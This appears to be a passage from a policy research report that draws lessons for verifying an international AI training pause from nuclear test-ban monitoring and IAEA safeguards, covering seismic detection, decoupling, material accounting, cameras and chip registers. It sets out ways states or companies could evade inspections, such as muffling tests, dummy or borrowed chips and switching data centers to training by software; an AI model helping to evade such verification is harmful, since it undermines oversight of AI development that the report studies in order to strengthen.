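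Hiding a large explosion would take an impractically large cavity. Kitov estimates that hiding one kiloton takes a cavity about 20 meters in radius, or roughly 33,000 cubic meters. The volume must grow in proportion to the yield, so ten kilotons would need a radius of about 43 meters. The builders would also have to hide the digging and keep radioactive gas from leaking to the surface, and they could not be sure in advance how well the cavity would muffle the blast.

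The Office of Technology Assessment combined these considerations into an estimate of what the United States could monitor in the Soviet Union:

| Size of test | Conclusion in 1988 |
|---|---|
| Above 10 kilotons | Stations outside the country are enough, and no method of hiding the test is credible |
| 1–2 to 10 kilotons | Hiding a test in salt is feasible, so monitors need stations inside the country and rules for mining blasts |
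| Below 1–2 kilotons | Hiding a test in granite is feasible too, and monitors might detect it without being able to identify it |

Timing a test to coincide with a large earthquake, another method of evasion, turned out to be less useful. The Norwegian instruments once recorded a Soviet test of about half a kiloton a minute after the waves from a large earthquake arrived. The earthquake hid the test on the standard recording, but the explosion stood out clearly when analysts kept only the higher frequencies.

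Experts disagreed about whether a complete ban could be verified. Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, argued that seismic networks could monitor one even if a country went to extreme lengths to evade detection. *Seismic verification of underground explosions* calls a verifiable comprehensive ban "a contradiction in terms", because no technology can give absolute assurance that nobody has set off a very small explosion. The disagreement was partly about seismology and partly about the standard of proof. A treaty can be worth having even if monitoring would miss the smallest tests, as long as those tests would not matter much.

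The Office of Technology Assessment suggested starting with a limit that monitors could already check, such as ten kilotons, and building a network designed for one or two kilotons. The parties would lower the limit as they learned what the network could do. The MIRI draft for AI instead sets a strict limit from the beginning.

On September 30, 2026, the US government set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the experiment imitated a decoupled nuclear blast.

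### The 150-kiloton dispute

The 1974 treaty allowed underground tests up to a limit, so monitors had to measure the size of explosions that everyone agreed had taken place. American scientists estimated yields from seismic magnitudes, using a formula based mainly on tests in Nevada.

The Nevada test site lies above unusually hot, partly molten rock that absorbs much of the energy of an explosion. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, is on cold, solid rock that transmits it well. The same bomb therefore produced a larger signal in Kazakhstan, and the Nevada formula overestimated its yield. Magnitude typically rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, so an upward bias of 0.3 makes a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of about 380 kilotons.

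Random error added to the confusion. Seismic estimates were usually said to be accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. About half of all tests exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would appear to break it. In 1987 the Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. Roughly as many American tests did when measured the same way. The office concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance.

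Random error gives a cheater little protection, because nobody can predict whether it will make a test look larger or smaller, and each additional illegal test increases the chance that one will look clearly too large. A constant bias is worse for the treaty, since it can make an honest country look guilty year after year. Monitors can remove most of this bias by calibrating their formula with explosions of known size at the other side's test site. Monitors who estimated FLOP from a data center's electricity use would introduce the same kind of bias if they assumed the wrong efficiency for its chips.

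The Reagan administration preferred to measure the yield on site with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb, and the expanding shock wave crushes it. How fast the cable is crushed shows the yield to within a factor of 1.3. The method requires foreign staff and equipment at every test, and it can't detect secret tests elsewhere. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismic methods could become about as accurate once the parties had calibrated the site. Private cooperation had already begun to supply better data. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near the Kazakh site, and one of them clearly recorded a chemical explosion of just ten tons from 255 km away.

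The two governments eventually negotiated extensive new verification protocols. The US Senate consented to the treaty unanimously on September 25, 1990, 16 years after it was signed. Van der Vink and Paine describe the vote as the end of a nearly decade-long debate.

### An automated network with human reviewers

The network for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty comes closest to the automated monitoring that some people propose for AI. It will have 337 facilities when complete, and 307 were certified and operating in February 2026. Most detect waves in the ground, oceans or air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

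Computers pick out possible signals at each station and then work out which signals came from the same event. They produce a first list of events within an hour, a second within four hours and a third within six. Analysts at the data center in Vienna then review every event on the third list. They discard false events, correct the locations of real ones and search for any that the computers missed. The CTBTO says this review cuts the number of events by about half.

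*Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact figure for the first list. Of 587,407 automatic events from October 2013 to November 2023, only 41.6% matched an event that the analysts accepted. The computers often create false events by combining unrelated signals from distant stations. They also miss real events. About 20% of the events in the analysts' bulletin are missing from the third automatic list, according to *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (2023), though Kitov's figures imply a share closer to 40%.

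Cohen and colleagues tried to automate part of the analysts' judgment. Analysts consider which stations should have recorded an event of a given size and location, and become suspicious if a nearby station recorded nothing. The older software does not account for these missing detections. The researchers turned them into a score and trained several models on the analysts' past decisions. With each model set to keep 95% of real events, an easily explained model rejected 59% of the false ones, and the most accurate model rejected 72%.

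Of every 100 automatically detected events, about 42 are real and 58 are false. The best filter would pass 40 of the real events and 16 of the false ones. This would save a lot of work, but it would discard two real events before anyone saw them, and a state hiding a nuclear test would want its test to be one of those two. Location helps predict which events are real, but the researchers excluded it from the final model because a state could exploit a filter that passed events from some regions more readily than others.

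The data center already uses another probabilistic program, NET-VISA. It models where events tend to happen, how waves travel and how often each station misses a signal or reports a false one. It then searches for the set of events that best explains what every station did and did not detect. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA missed 60% fewer events than the older program. In preliminary tests at the CTBTO, Le Bras, Kushida and colleagues (2017) found that it missed 40% fewer.

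These gains have had a limited effect on the analysts' final bulletin, because the analysts were already finding many of the missed events by hand. NET-VISA has run alongside the older program since January 2018, and analysts see only the NET-VISA events that the older program missed. The bulletin grew by 4.6% over the following three years, or about seven events a day. Le Bras writes that NET-VISA will replace the older program if it earns enough confidence.

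Staffing also affects the detection threshold. *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026) lists the people available for review as one of the constraints on the official bulletin. Kitov reports that waveform cross-correlation, which searches recordings for signals resembling those of known past events, has found 50% to 70% more events meeting the official criteria than the bulletin contains.

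After the review, another program screens out events that are clearly natural, for example because they are too deep. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, describe what happens to the 34,000 to 39,000 events in the reviewed bulletin each year:

| Result of screening | Share of reviewed events |
|---|---|
| Clearly natural or non-nuclear | 32% |
| Too small to screen (magnitude below 3.5) | 35% |
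| Not enough data | 19% |
| Screened, but not ruled out | 14% |

The last row alone comes to about 5,000 events a year, or 14 a day. Few would look suspicious to a government, which can also consider where they happened and what else it knows. The network narrows down the possibilities and leaves any accusation to states. Its designers chose to keep too many events rather than too few. The computers calculate a ratio of P-waves to S-waves for nearby events but don't use it for screening, because the member states' technical working group decided that it might remove a real explosion.

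The CTBTO says the network can currently identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT (half a kiloton) or more. The threshold varies by region, and Kitov estimates that the official bulletin for western China and its surroundings is complete only above about magnitude 4. Decoupling raises the yield at which a test can be identified. At the factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock, a muffled five-kiloton test would look like one of 125 to 250 tonnes.

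### Three disputed signals

On September 22, 1979, an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light over the ocean between South Africa and Antarctica. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere produce this pattern, and Vela satellites had recorded it dozens of times before, always from real tests. But data from other instruments did not conclusively confirm an explosion. In 1980 a White House panel of scientists concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, and suggested that sunlight might have reflected off debris from a tiny meteoroid that hit the satellite. Many intelligence officials and weapons scientists believed that it was a test, with Israel or South Africa as the main suspects. The US government has never publicly settled the question.

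In the second case, more data resolved a false alarm. On August 16, 1997, seismometers recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near the Russian Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya, where American intelligence had noticed activity. Some US officials suspected a nuclear test. When seismologists added data from more stations, they located the event under the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the test site. That autumn, a CIA panel concluded that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity at the site. The suspicion still lasted for weeks, and it arose just as the United States was considering whether to ratify the new treaty.

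The third dispute remains open. On February 6, 2026, US Undersecretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and using decoupling to hide it. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, later said the event had a magnitude of 2.75. According to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than a single explosion. China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

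At magnitude 2.75, the event was tiny by the standards of the Lop Nur test site in western China. Ten known tests there between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026), so even the weakest produced waves about 140 times as large. Without decoupling, a magnitude of 2.75 would mean an explosion of only a few tons. With decoupling, if the apparent yield was five tons, the true yield could have been 350 tons in a salt cavity or 100 to 200 tons in hard rock. It is uncertain which factor applies. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, call the area suited to decoupling because of its salt, but Liang notes that China conducted its earlier tests in granite and other rock.

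The CTBTO's executive secretary, Robert Floyd, first said that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test at that time. On February 17, the CTBTO (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, both so far below 500 tonnes that it could not confidently assess their cause from its data alone. The published coordinates put them about 60 km apart, which is hard to reconcile with a single explosion, although locations for such weak signals can be very inaccurate. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, independently found a small signal with strong P-waves, as an explosion would produce. But it warned that an earthquake can look the same when only one good station has recorded it, and it could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

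Other evidence has not helped much. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one tunnel area from March 26 and June 25, 2020, and saw no significant change, but they note that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace. Kitov reprocessed three days of seismic data with waveform cross-correlation and found 30 events in the wider region, where the official bulletin listed one. Most happened at times of day that suggest mining and in places with a history of small events. Analysts would still have to confirm these software detections, but if the region produces about ten such events a day, one more on the day in question is weak evidence of a nuclear test.

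The measurements are uncertain even for the one officially listed event. The CTBTO's bulletin gives it a magnitude of 3.87 and a depth of zero. The US Geological Survey recorded what was apparently the same event, at the same minute, with a magnitude of 4.1 and a depth of 10 km. Depth is one of the best ways to rule out an explosion, yet the two estimates differ by 10 km for an event more than ten times as strong as the alleged test.

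The American government may have secret intelligence that better supports its accusation. Other countries can't evaluate that intelligence, so whether they believe the accusation depends on how much they trust Washington. The two sides could also disagree about what counts as a violation. Rodgers and Bermudez note that the 1996 treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States interprets it as forbidding any self-sustaining chain reaction, including those far too small for a seismometer to detect.

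### An inspection that nobody can request yet

Under the 1996 treaty, a member state can request an on-site inspection in such cases. The 51-member Executive Council must decide within 96 hours, and at least 30 members must vote in favor for it to go ahead. The treaty sets no annual quota of the kind that negotiators failed to agree on in 1963, but an accused state with enough allies on the council can block an inspection. An inspection can cover up to 1,000 square kilometers and extend no more than 50 km in any direction, so inspectors would need to know the location fairly precisely before they started. The two events that the CTBTO reported in 2020 would not fit into a single inspection area.

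Inspectors need to arrive soon after a suspected test because the evidence fades. They would look for aftershocks, which die away, and for radioactive gases such as xenon-133, half of which decays in about five days. The United States made its accusation public more than five years after the alleged test.

None of these powers exist yet. The treaty has 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, but it takes effect only when 44 listed states have all ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, although the physicist Sidney Drell had testified that it could be "effectively verified", as the Federation of American Scientists recorded. The network therefore operates provisionally. It can collect and share data, but nobody has the right to inspect a site when the data are ambiguous.

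### How far the comparison with AI goes

The biggest difference between nuclear tests and AI training is the signal they send abroad. A nuclear explosion releases its energy in an instant, and rock carries the seismic waves across borders whether or not the host government cooperates. A training run sends no distinctive signal abroad. An AI agreement that banned only what outsiders can detect, as the 1963 test ban did, would therefore cover much less.

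AI monitors would also start with less experience. Seismologists learned to recognize explosions from decades of earthquake records and many real tests, 1,054 of them American, but there is no comparable collection of secret training runs. A small nuclear violation may also matter less than a small violation of an AI pause. According to the National Academies report that Liang cites, explosions below 100 tons would help mainly with safety tests and simple low-yield weapons. A state that secretly tests a bomb still has to build an arsenal, whereas a successful training run produces a finished model that its owner can copy at once.

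AI monitors would have more time to detect a violation than nuclear test monitors do, though. A nuclear explosion is over in less than a second, and monitors who miss it have to rely on fading traces. A large training run takes weeks and the chips remain afterward, so inspectors could arrive late and still find evidence if they knew which building to enter.

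## Nuclear safeguards: measurement error, remote cameras and undeclared plants

Data centers resemble nuclear plants more than nuclear test sites, because most of what happens inside them would be legal during a pause. Monitors would have to find a small forbidden part of a large permitted activity. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has done this job at nuclear plants for more than 60 years. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and accept the agency's inspections, known as safeguards. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency made nearly 3,000 checks in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

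### Turning "no diversion" into numbers

The IAEA cannot prove that a country has diverted no nuclear material, because every measurement has some error. Instead, it tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make one bomb. How quickly it must detect the loss depends on how long a well-prepared state would take to turn the material into metal bomb parts.

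The table shows the quantities and conversion times in the 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The last column gives the traditional detection deadlines, which Lyman (2005) takes as the agency's goals in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
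| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A state that took plutonium metal could therefore finish the bomb parts well before the one-month deadline. The IAEA may also extend the deadlines for countries where it has found no sign of secret nuclear work, and it now sets targets for each country after studying how that country could obtain enough material for a bomb.

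In the 1970s, an advisory group recommended a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion and a false alarm rate below 5%. The current glossary gives 1% as an example of an acceptable false alarm rate and lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common detection probabilities for planning inspections. According to the deterrence formula from game theory, even a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the penalty for getting caught is at least four times the gain.

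When the material comes in separate containers, inspectors can reach these levels by checking a random sample. The agency calculates the number to check as

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of containers, β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion, and D is the number of containers a cheater would have to empty to get a significant quantity. Suppose a store has 1,000 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, so a cheater must empty four. Inspectors need to measure 438 containers for a 90% chance of finding at least one empty one, 160 for a 50% chance and 55 for a 20% chance. This assumes that they always recognize an empty container when they measure it. A cheater who took a little from every container would force them to use slower and more precise measurements.

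### Weighing plutonium

Sampling works less well at plants where nuclear material is a liquid or a powder. Reprocessing plants, for example, dissolve used reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. Inspectors check such a plant much as an auditor checks a bank account:

material unaccounted for = starting stock + additions − removals − final stock

For countable items such as fuel rods, there should be no difference between the amount recorded and the amount found, and any difference needs an explanation. For liquids and powders, the difference is almost never zero. The IAEA expects a typical measurement error of 0.2% of the material at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plutonium reprocessing plant and 25% at a separate store for waste.

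A plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a 1% measurement error has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors have to tolerate any apparent shortfall up to 1.645 times the uncertainty, or 132 kg. A true loss has a 95% chance of setting off the alarm only if it is at least twice that, about 263 kg, which is enough for more than 30 bombs. If someone took one significant quantity, 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be about 6%, compared with 5% if nobody had taken anything.

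In 1990 Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this calculation for Japan's planned Rokkasho plant and got 246 kg. By then the IAEA had already adopted a weaker goal based on what its instruments could detect. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) object in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that the agency lowered its standard to fit its safeguards instead of improving the safeguards to meet the standard. The expected error at reprocessing plants is still the 1% it was in 1990.

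One remedy is to close the books more often. If the error is always 1% of the plutonium that has passed through since the last balance, the example plant's figures improve quickly:

| Time between balances | Plutonium processed | Uncertainty | Loss detected with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
| 1 month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| 1 week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

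Weekly balances would thus detect the sudden theft of one bomb's worth of material. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week of preparation, cleaning and measurement, so a plant that did one every week would never run. Operators have to estimate the material in the pipes and tanks while the plant is working, which adds error that isn't in the table.

Weekly balances are also weaker against slow theft. Someone who took 8 kg over a year would remove about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly uncertainty. If the errors were independent between weeks, they would partly cancel, and the uncertainty over the year would fall from 80 kg to about 11 kg. But a badly calibrated instrument makes the same error every week, so repeating the measurement doesn't reduce it. Testing every week at a 5% false alarm rate would also produce two or three false alarms a year. Kuperman and colleagues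 warn that frequent false alarms have led operators to ignore alarms or switch the system off.

### Losses that took years to explain

These errors caused long disputes at plants. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, powder stuck to the equipment and collected in its cracks, and by 1994 about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. The operator had instruments to measure plutonium in place, but their uncertainty was about 15%, so even if all 69 kg was still in the equipment, the IAEA could not be confident that 8 kg hadn't gone missing. It wanted the operator to cut the equipment open, but the operator refused until an outside group made the discrepancy public. Cleaning and replacing the equipment cost $100 million. In November 1996, more than two years after the disclosure, the operator announced that less than 10 kg remained unexplained.

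An audit published in February 2005 found nearly 30 kg of plutonium unaccounted for at Sellafield in England. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*, the authorities said this was within international standards and that there was no evidence of a real loss. Three months later, the public learned that a broken pipe at the site's Thorp reprocessing plant had leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium onto the floor of a sealed cell. The leak had gone unnoticed for eight months, although in 2001 the operator and European inspectors had described the plant's accounting as working in "near real time". The accounting staff did notice the discrepancy before any safety alarm revealed the leak.

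Nobody is known to have stolen plutonium in either case. Innocent shortfalls are still a problem for a treaty, because they look the same as theft until someone finds the missing material. Finding it took months or years, even though the plants were cooperating.

### Seals, cameras and unattended sensors

The IAEA relies less on measurement by keeping material under watch after measuring it. If inspectors weigh a container, seal it and later find the seal intact, they don't have to weigh it again. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge".

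Some seals are simple devices with unique markings that inspectors examine on site or send to headquarters. Others run a loop of optical fiber through a container's lid and record every opening electronically. Cameras watch storage pools and doorways around the clock. Unattended sensors measure radiation or heat. They can be used, for example, to count used fuel bundles as they leave a reactor or to calculate how much power it has produced. Unexpected readings might mean that the operator has been making plutonium in secret.

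This equipment does much of the work that would otherwise require an inspector on site. It also reduces radiation exposure and interferes less with the plant. Where the host state agrees, the equipment sends encrypted data to the agency's offices. At some plants, software confirms that the operator's declarations match sensor records before the operator takes an irreversible step, such as welding a fuel container shut.

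The IAEA plans for equipment failures. Equipment regularly reports its own condition, so technicians can often repair it before a gap in monitoring becomes serious. Where remeasuring the material would be difficult, inspectors usually install two independent systems, such as a seal and a camera. If both fail, someone has to measure the material again. When a seal is broken, the agency checks what is in the container rather than treating the broken seal as proof of theft. Inspectors still have to take samples, confirm that a plant matches its declared design, and make surprise visits.

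Seals and cameras cannot cover everything. Kuperman and colleagues point out that cameras can't usefully watch the maze of pipes, valves and tanks that makes up large parts of a reprocessing plant. Companies also have secrets to protect. In 2004 inspectors at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant found much of the equipment hidden behind walls and coverings, and it took months to negotiate access. As a compromise, IAEA inspectors at some centrifuge plants may enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but only a limited number of times.

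### Letting software review the footage

Thousands of hours of video are of little use if nobody has time to watch them. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026), from a US national laboratory, describes the growing volume of footage as a strain on the IAEA's resources. Most of the footage shows either nothing happening or ordinary work that the operator has declared.

Software already does part of the review. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes a tool that inspectors at Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards system, are starting to use. It reduces the number of events that people have to review by 98%. The Joint Research Centre, which developed the tool, says it still finds everything that matters.

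The tool's developers had few training examples. Ordinary image-recognition models have not been trained on images of the specialized flasks and cranes in nuclear plants, and every plant looks different. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, 2026) describes training a small, separate classifier for each camera and area of interest, on top of a general vision model. The software selects the images that a person most needs to label.

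A 98% reduction in work is little evidence of how the tool would perform against a deliberate cheater. Developers can test whether it recognizes ordinary movements of fuel, but they have few if any recordings of a state trying to hide a diversion from the camera. Participants in an IAEA technical meeting concluded that training should penalize missed events heavily and that AI could assist inspectors but not replace them. Mistakes matter less in this role than they would if software were the only check, because seals and measurements might still reveal what the software missed.

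### Iraq before 1991

All of these methods work only if inspectors are in the right building. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and the IAEA regularly inspected its research reactors and their fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. In the early 1980s, Iraq began a secret program to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. The inspectors had no routine access to those buildings because their job was to check declared material.

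The program came to light because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraqi troops out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programs and gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. A defector told the US government about the enrichment work. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the program in July.

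Once inspectors had these powers, they exposed the program in about three months, but it had already run for most of a decade. Declared material was also at risk. In August 1990 Iraq started a crash effort to build a bomb with highly enriched reactor fuel that was under safeguards, but the war interrupted it.

### North Korea, 1992–94

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let safeguards begin until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces at its reprocessing plant and had the dust analyzed. Some plutonium decays into americium, so the proportion of americium in a sample shows when the plutonium was last separated. The samples pointed to several separations between 1989 and 1991, so North Korea might have had much more plutonium than it had declared.

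American satellite images showed two hidden sites that appeared to store waste from this work, and samples from them could have helped settle the question. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors take the measurements they needed, which destroyed the best remaining evidence of how much plutonium it had made.

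In October 1994, a little over two years after the first suspicious samples, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its nuclear program under IAEA monitoring. The agreement postponed the inspections that might have revealed past production. It collapsed in late 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA had detected a false declaration from a few specks of dust within months of gaining access, but it could not force its way into the hidden sites.

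### The Additional Protocol

These two cases changed the aim of safeguards. Until then, inspectors had mostly checked whether a state's declarations were correct. From 1993 the IAEA also worked on ways to check whether the declarations were complete, and in 1997 its board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report much more about their nuclear industry, including research and equipment manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. They must also admit inspectors to more places at short notice and let them take environmental samples there.

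The protocol took effect slowly because each state had to accept it separately. In 1999, eight years after Iraq's program came to light, the IAEA first concluded that all nuclear material in a particular country was in peaceful use. By about 2020, according to an agency fact sheet, 136 states had the protocol in force.

The IAEA may reduce routine checks at declared plants once it has concluded that a country has no hidden ones, on the reasoning that a state would need a hidden plant to turn stolen material into a bomb. Kuperman and colleagues consider the reduction risky, since it relies on the agency finding every secret plant and on nobody sending the material abroad. Lyman reports that the agency's own head of safeguards conceded that the Additional Protocol wouldn't guarantee finding all undeclared activities.

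### Iran: exposure, cameras and lost access

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed that Iran was building secret nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. IAEA inspections found that Iran had violated its obligations. The agency reported this to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the disclosure. Negotiations eventually led to the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran limited its enrichment and accepted far more monitoring in return for sanctions relief.

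Dust was again valuable evidence during the first inspections. In 2003 inspectors found particles of enriched uranium at a workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had renovated the building before letting them take samples.

The monitoring under the 2015 deal broke down for political reasons. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped complying. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and began withholding camera recordings from the IAEA. That September, Iran and the agency agreed that inspectors could service the cameras (Iran International, *Agency inspectors will repair surveillance cameras in Iran in the coming days*, 2021), but the recordings would stay in Iran. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras, after the agency's board had criticized it for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The agency later said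 it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

Inspectors continued to visit Iran's declared enrichment plants until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites over 12 days and all inspection stopped. By that November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but not the bombed ones, according to a statement by the agency's director general (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on February 28, 2026, and access shrank again. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that the agency's only recent visit was to the Bushehr power plant in September 2026. That month, 15 months after the first attacks, the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council.

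Before the June 2025 attacks, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. This stock contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, and the IAEA does not know what has happened to it. The IAEA also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and that inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began.

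Iran and Western governments disagree about who is responsible for the halt in inspections. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting in November. *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026), from Iran's state-run Press TV, quotes Iran as arguing that normal inspections are "materially impracticable" under continuous attack. Iran's ambassador said in November that blaming Iran confused cause and effect. The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but it insisted in 2025 that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

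Whoever is right, the attacks made the agency lose track of the material that most worried the attackers. An AI agreement enforced by military action could have the same problem, since bombing a declared data center might end inspections in the rest of the country. Governments would also need to act faster than they did in these cases. In Gan's model of an AI pause, the response window starts at 12 months and gets shorter. The North Korean freeze took about two years to negotiate, and the first sanctions on Iran took more than four years.

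### What carries over to chips

AI chips are much easier to account for than plutonium. They are solid objects with serial numbers, so the count should match the records exactly, whereas inspectors at a plutonium plant may have to estimate whether a missing 1% is stuck in the pipes. Under the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors would have a good chance of detecting missing chips by checking a small share of the total. Suppose a data center has declared 100,000 chips and the owner has secretly removed 1,000. Inspectors who check 230 randomly chosen positions have a 90% chance of finding at least one chip missing. To detect the removal of 100 chips with the same probability, they would have to check about 2,280.

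Cheaters could try tricks familiar from nuclear safeguards. They could put dummy chips in the racks, as a state might substitute fake fuel rods, or borrow chips from another site before an inspection. The IAEA counters borrowing by inspecting several sites at the same time, and seals on the racks would help too. Inspectors would also have to confirm that chips reported as broken really were, or cheaters could remove working chips by reporting them as scrap.

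The North Korean case suggests that an inventory of chips could be incomplete from the start, and counting the declared chips would not reveal the undeclared ones. An AI counterpart to the IAEA would therefore need an equivalent of the Additional Protocol from the first day.

The greater difficulty is that operators can misuse chips without removing them. A uranium enrichment plant is the closest nuclear parallel, since its centrifuges can make either reactor fuel or bomb material. But operators who switch to bomb material usually have to rearrange pipes or feed the uranium through again, and they leave particles that inspectors can find long afterward. Switching a data center from inference to training takes only new software. The chips look the same, and the evidence is in records and model weights that the owner can hide or delete.

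A forbidden computation can also be quick. A training run on 100,000 H100 chips at half their rated speed would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours. Inspectors can reweigh the plutonium in a store after a camera fails for six hours, but if the equipment recording a data center's work fails for that long, recounting the chips will not show what they computed in the meantime.

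## Finding undeclared chips and data centers: field evidence

Monitors could look for undeclared data centers by searching for the buildings or by tracking chips from the factory and investigating any that go missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends doing both but relying mainly on tracking chips. Secret data centers may be hard to detect, and several smaller sites can increasingly train a model together, so a cheater might not need one conspicuous building. The chip supply chain is easier to monitor because it involves few companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them.

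Monitors could count new chips as they left the factory, but companies have already sold millions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures this stock in H100-equivalents, a unit in which one newer B200 chip counts as about 2.5. It puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. Chinese companies also make AI chips, which do not appear in Nvidia's sales records, so a complete count would also require inspectors in Chinese factories.

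### Registers and physical counts

A chip register would record each chip's serial number, owner and location from manufacture to scrapping. Monitors could then check that every chip was either in use at a known address or destroyed. The register would be hard to keep up to date. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Tavenner (2026) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands.

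Small errors in a chip register can hide a lot of compute. In a stock of 22 million H100-equivalents, a 0.1% error is 22,000. If owners scrapped 1% of their chips each year, 220,000 H100-equivalents would leave the register legitimately, so inspectors would have to see the dead chips or do the destruction themselves.

The gap was much larger at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. That left about 50,000 chips unaccounted for. Comparing the two records could not show where they were, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

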